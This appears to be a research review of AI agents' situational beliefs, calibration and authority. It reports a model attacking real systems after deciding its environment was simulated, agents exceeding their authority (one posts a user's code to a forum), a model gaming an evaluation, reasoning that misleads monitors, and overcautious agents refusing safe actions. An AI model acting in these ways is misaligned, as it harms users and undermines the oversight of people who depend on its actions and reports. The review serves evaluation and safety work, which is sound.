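Claude Mythos 5 did not apply anything like that standard. Anthropic at first attributed the model's attack mainly to a false belief that the internet it had reached was simulated. The company later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output on its own, they were much more likely to recognise it as coming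 from a real system. The copies had no attack under way, so they had less reason to prefer an answer that would allow one to continue.

The internal research model that stopped when it realised its target was real may have done so by chance. According to the assessment, when the researchers restarted that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new attempts.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the 30% is hard to interpret. They might also attack real systems after wrongly concluding that those systems were simulated, or they might be able to tell real systems from simulated ones.

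A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument led them to find no real harm. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of where it is. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

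Outside investigators have had the same difficulty. After an agent took real-world actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute could not say how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. Models also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's assessments but was completely wrong about what was being measured in about 70% of the samples. Builders therefore can't assume that an agent's suspicion of being tested always makes it look better than it is.

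### Agents that doubt their own good conclusions

Most studies of agents' confidence find that agents are overconfident, but agents can also back away from conclusions they have good reason to accept. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages, so they could not look up what had happened. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with an average squared error of 0.131, and its probabilities were well calibrated overall.

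Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts. Some were the least accurate in absolute terms, and others were the furthest behind a stronger forecasting system the researchers had built. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130. One type of error was producing a very good forecast and then falling back to a more conservative one.

In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, FutureSearch describes a case from its own study in which an agent had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. About 1.1 million had voted in the primary, and turnout in past general elections had been 1.22 times primary turnout, which implied 1.34 million voters. The agent did this calculation, called the ratio "unstable across cycles", and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

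The agent was right that the calculation was shaky. Turnout would have missed the threshold if the ratio had been below 1.18 instead of 1.22. If such ratios typically vary by 0.2 (an invented figure), the calculation supports a probability of only about 58%. But doubt about the ratio is a reason to move the forecast towards 50%, and the agent went well past that, to 25%. That is a fairly confident prediction of low turnout, and the agent needed evidence for it beyond the instability of the ratio.

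Another example from FutureSearch is an 8% forecast for a UN ceasefire resolution that passed by the route the agent had identified. An example of overconfidence is an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, which did not happen.

The reviewers looked only at forecasts that had gone badly, so they were bound to find some low forecasts for events that happened. Their review shows that this kind of error exists, but not that Opus 4.6 was too cautious on average. Opus 4.6 is also an older model. On FutureSearch's next benchmark, run between June and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 did better than other single models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

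*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight frontier models and found that on about a quarter of questions they did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. This result does not by itself show overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 75% every time would also do worse than the constant forecast on a quarter of questions, those where the less likely outcome occurred.

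Useful doubt may involve asking how a forecast could turn out wrong. In Liptay and colleagues' study, this was among the three most prominent features in 38% of the stronger system's explanations, compared with 10% for Opus 4.6. That system's format may have encouraged this, so the comparison doesn't prove that the habit improved its accuracy. Still, listing specific ways to be wrong gives an agent something to investigate, while generally avoiding strong conclusions does not.

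A developer can test for such retreats by letting the agent run a check that proves the action is safe. If the agent confirms that a database is a disposable copy and still refuses to delete it, its caution no longer depends on the evidence.

### Acting without permission and acting without knowledge

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than their users asked for. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a definition of success, and a list of actions that exceed the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent also posts the user's code there.

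The software did not block the unauthorised actions, and every task had a permitted way to finish. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning. The study covered 6,864 runs, using four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates for individual configurations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate (19.1% versus 19.3%).

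Lacking permission is different from lacking knowledge. The July agent had permission to repair the schema but apparently didn't know what its command would do. The agent that posted code on the forum presumably knew what posting does, but nobody had authorised the post. The 19.2% covers both problems, because some tasks offer a convenient shortcut that the user hasn't allowed, while others contain outdated documentation, an ambiguous instruction, or a forged approval.

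To test whether an agent took an unauthorised action because it lacked knowledge, a builder can supply the missing fact and run the task again. If correct documentation stops the action, the agent lacked knowledge. If a separate copy of the agent can identify that the user hasn't permitted the action, but the agent takes it anyway, more facts are unlikely to help. By contrast, Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what was allowed in the security exercises, which may be why clues about authorisation reduced its attacks.

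Zhang and colleagues also compared matched versions of the tasks. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance, so there is little sign that higher stakes made them more careful. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a tempting item next to the one they were supposed to handle, than when a malicious message told them to or misled them about their authority (23.5% versus 17.6%). One would expect this from agents that have learned to recognise attacks but not the limits of a request, although the malicious messages may also have been less tempting.

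Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. This is only an association. In 214 of the 313 runs that included both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent did not ask a question until after its first unauthorised action. A test that counts questions without checking when they were asked would credit those agents with caution.

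### How often an agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses samples of interactive sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

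Claude Code also asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. If complex tasks involve more decisions, an agent that asked questions after a fixed share of decisions, chosen at random, might produce the same pattern.

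The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). A builder could review those interruptions to see whether the agent had grounds to ask first. This would miss mistakes that nobody noticed in time, and Claude itself classified the reasons, which may have introduced errors.

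### A score that counts three kinds of failure

A test that counts only harmful acts favours an agent that does nothing, and one that counts only finished tasks favours an agent that never checks. A combined score avoids both problems:

points lost = harmful acts × harm + needless checks × price of a check + unfinished tasks × value of a task

In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks. It loses 20 points for a harmful act, 1 for an unfinished task, and 0.1 for a needless check. A task counts as unfinished only if the agent could have completed it safely. If a run is both harmful and unfinished, the agent loses points for both.

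| Agent | Harmful acts | Needless checks | Unfinished tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Hedging (warns, then acts anyway) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Selective | 1 | 10 | 2 | **23** |
| Timid | 0 | 80 | 30 | 38 |

The timid agent does no harm but loses more points than the selective one. The hedging agent gets no credit for its warnings because they changed nothing.

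The selective agent is best as long as a harmful act loses between 0.6 and 35 points, but above that the timid agent is better. Because the ranking depends on the weights, the builder should set them before seeing the results, and separately for jobs with very different stakes. The number of tasks also matters, because an agent with no harmful acts in 100 tasks could still have a true rate of about 3%. At 20 points per harmful act, that would add 60 points to the timid agent's loss over 100 tasks.

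Needless checks may deserve a heavier penalty when they go to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. A needless question therefore makes the next necessary one less likely to get a proper answer.

Part of this score can be calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results. In one agent program, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort exceeded its authority in 16.8% of runs and finished 60.8% of tasks. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort exceeded its authority in 19.9% of runs and finished 95.8% of tasks. Gemini exceeded its authority less often, but it scores better overall only if each unauthorised action is at least 11 times as bad as an unfinished task. The comparison leaves out needless questions, the third kind of failure, because Zhang and colleagues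 did not judge which questions were needless.
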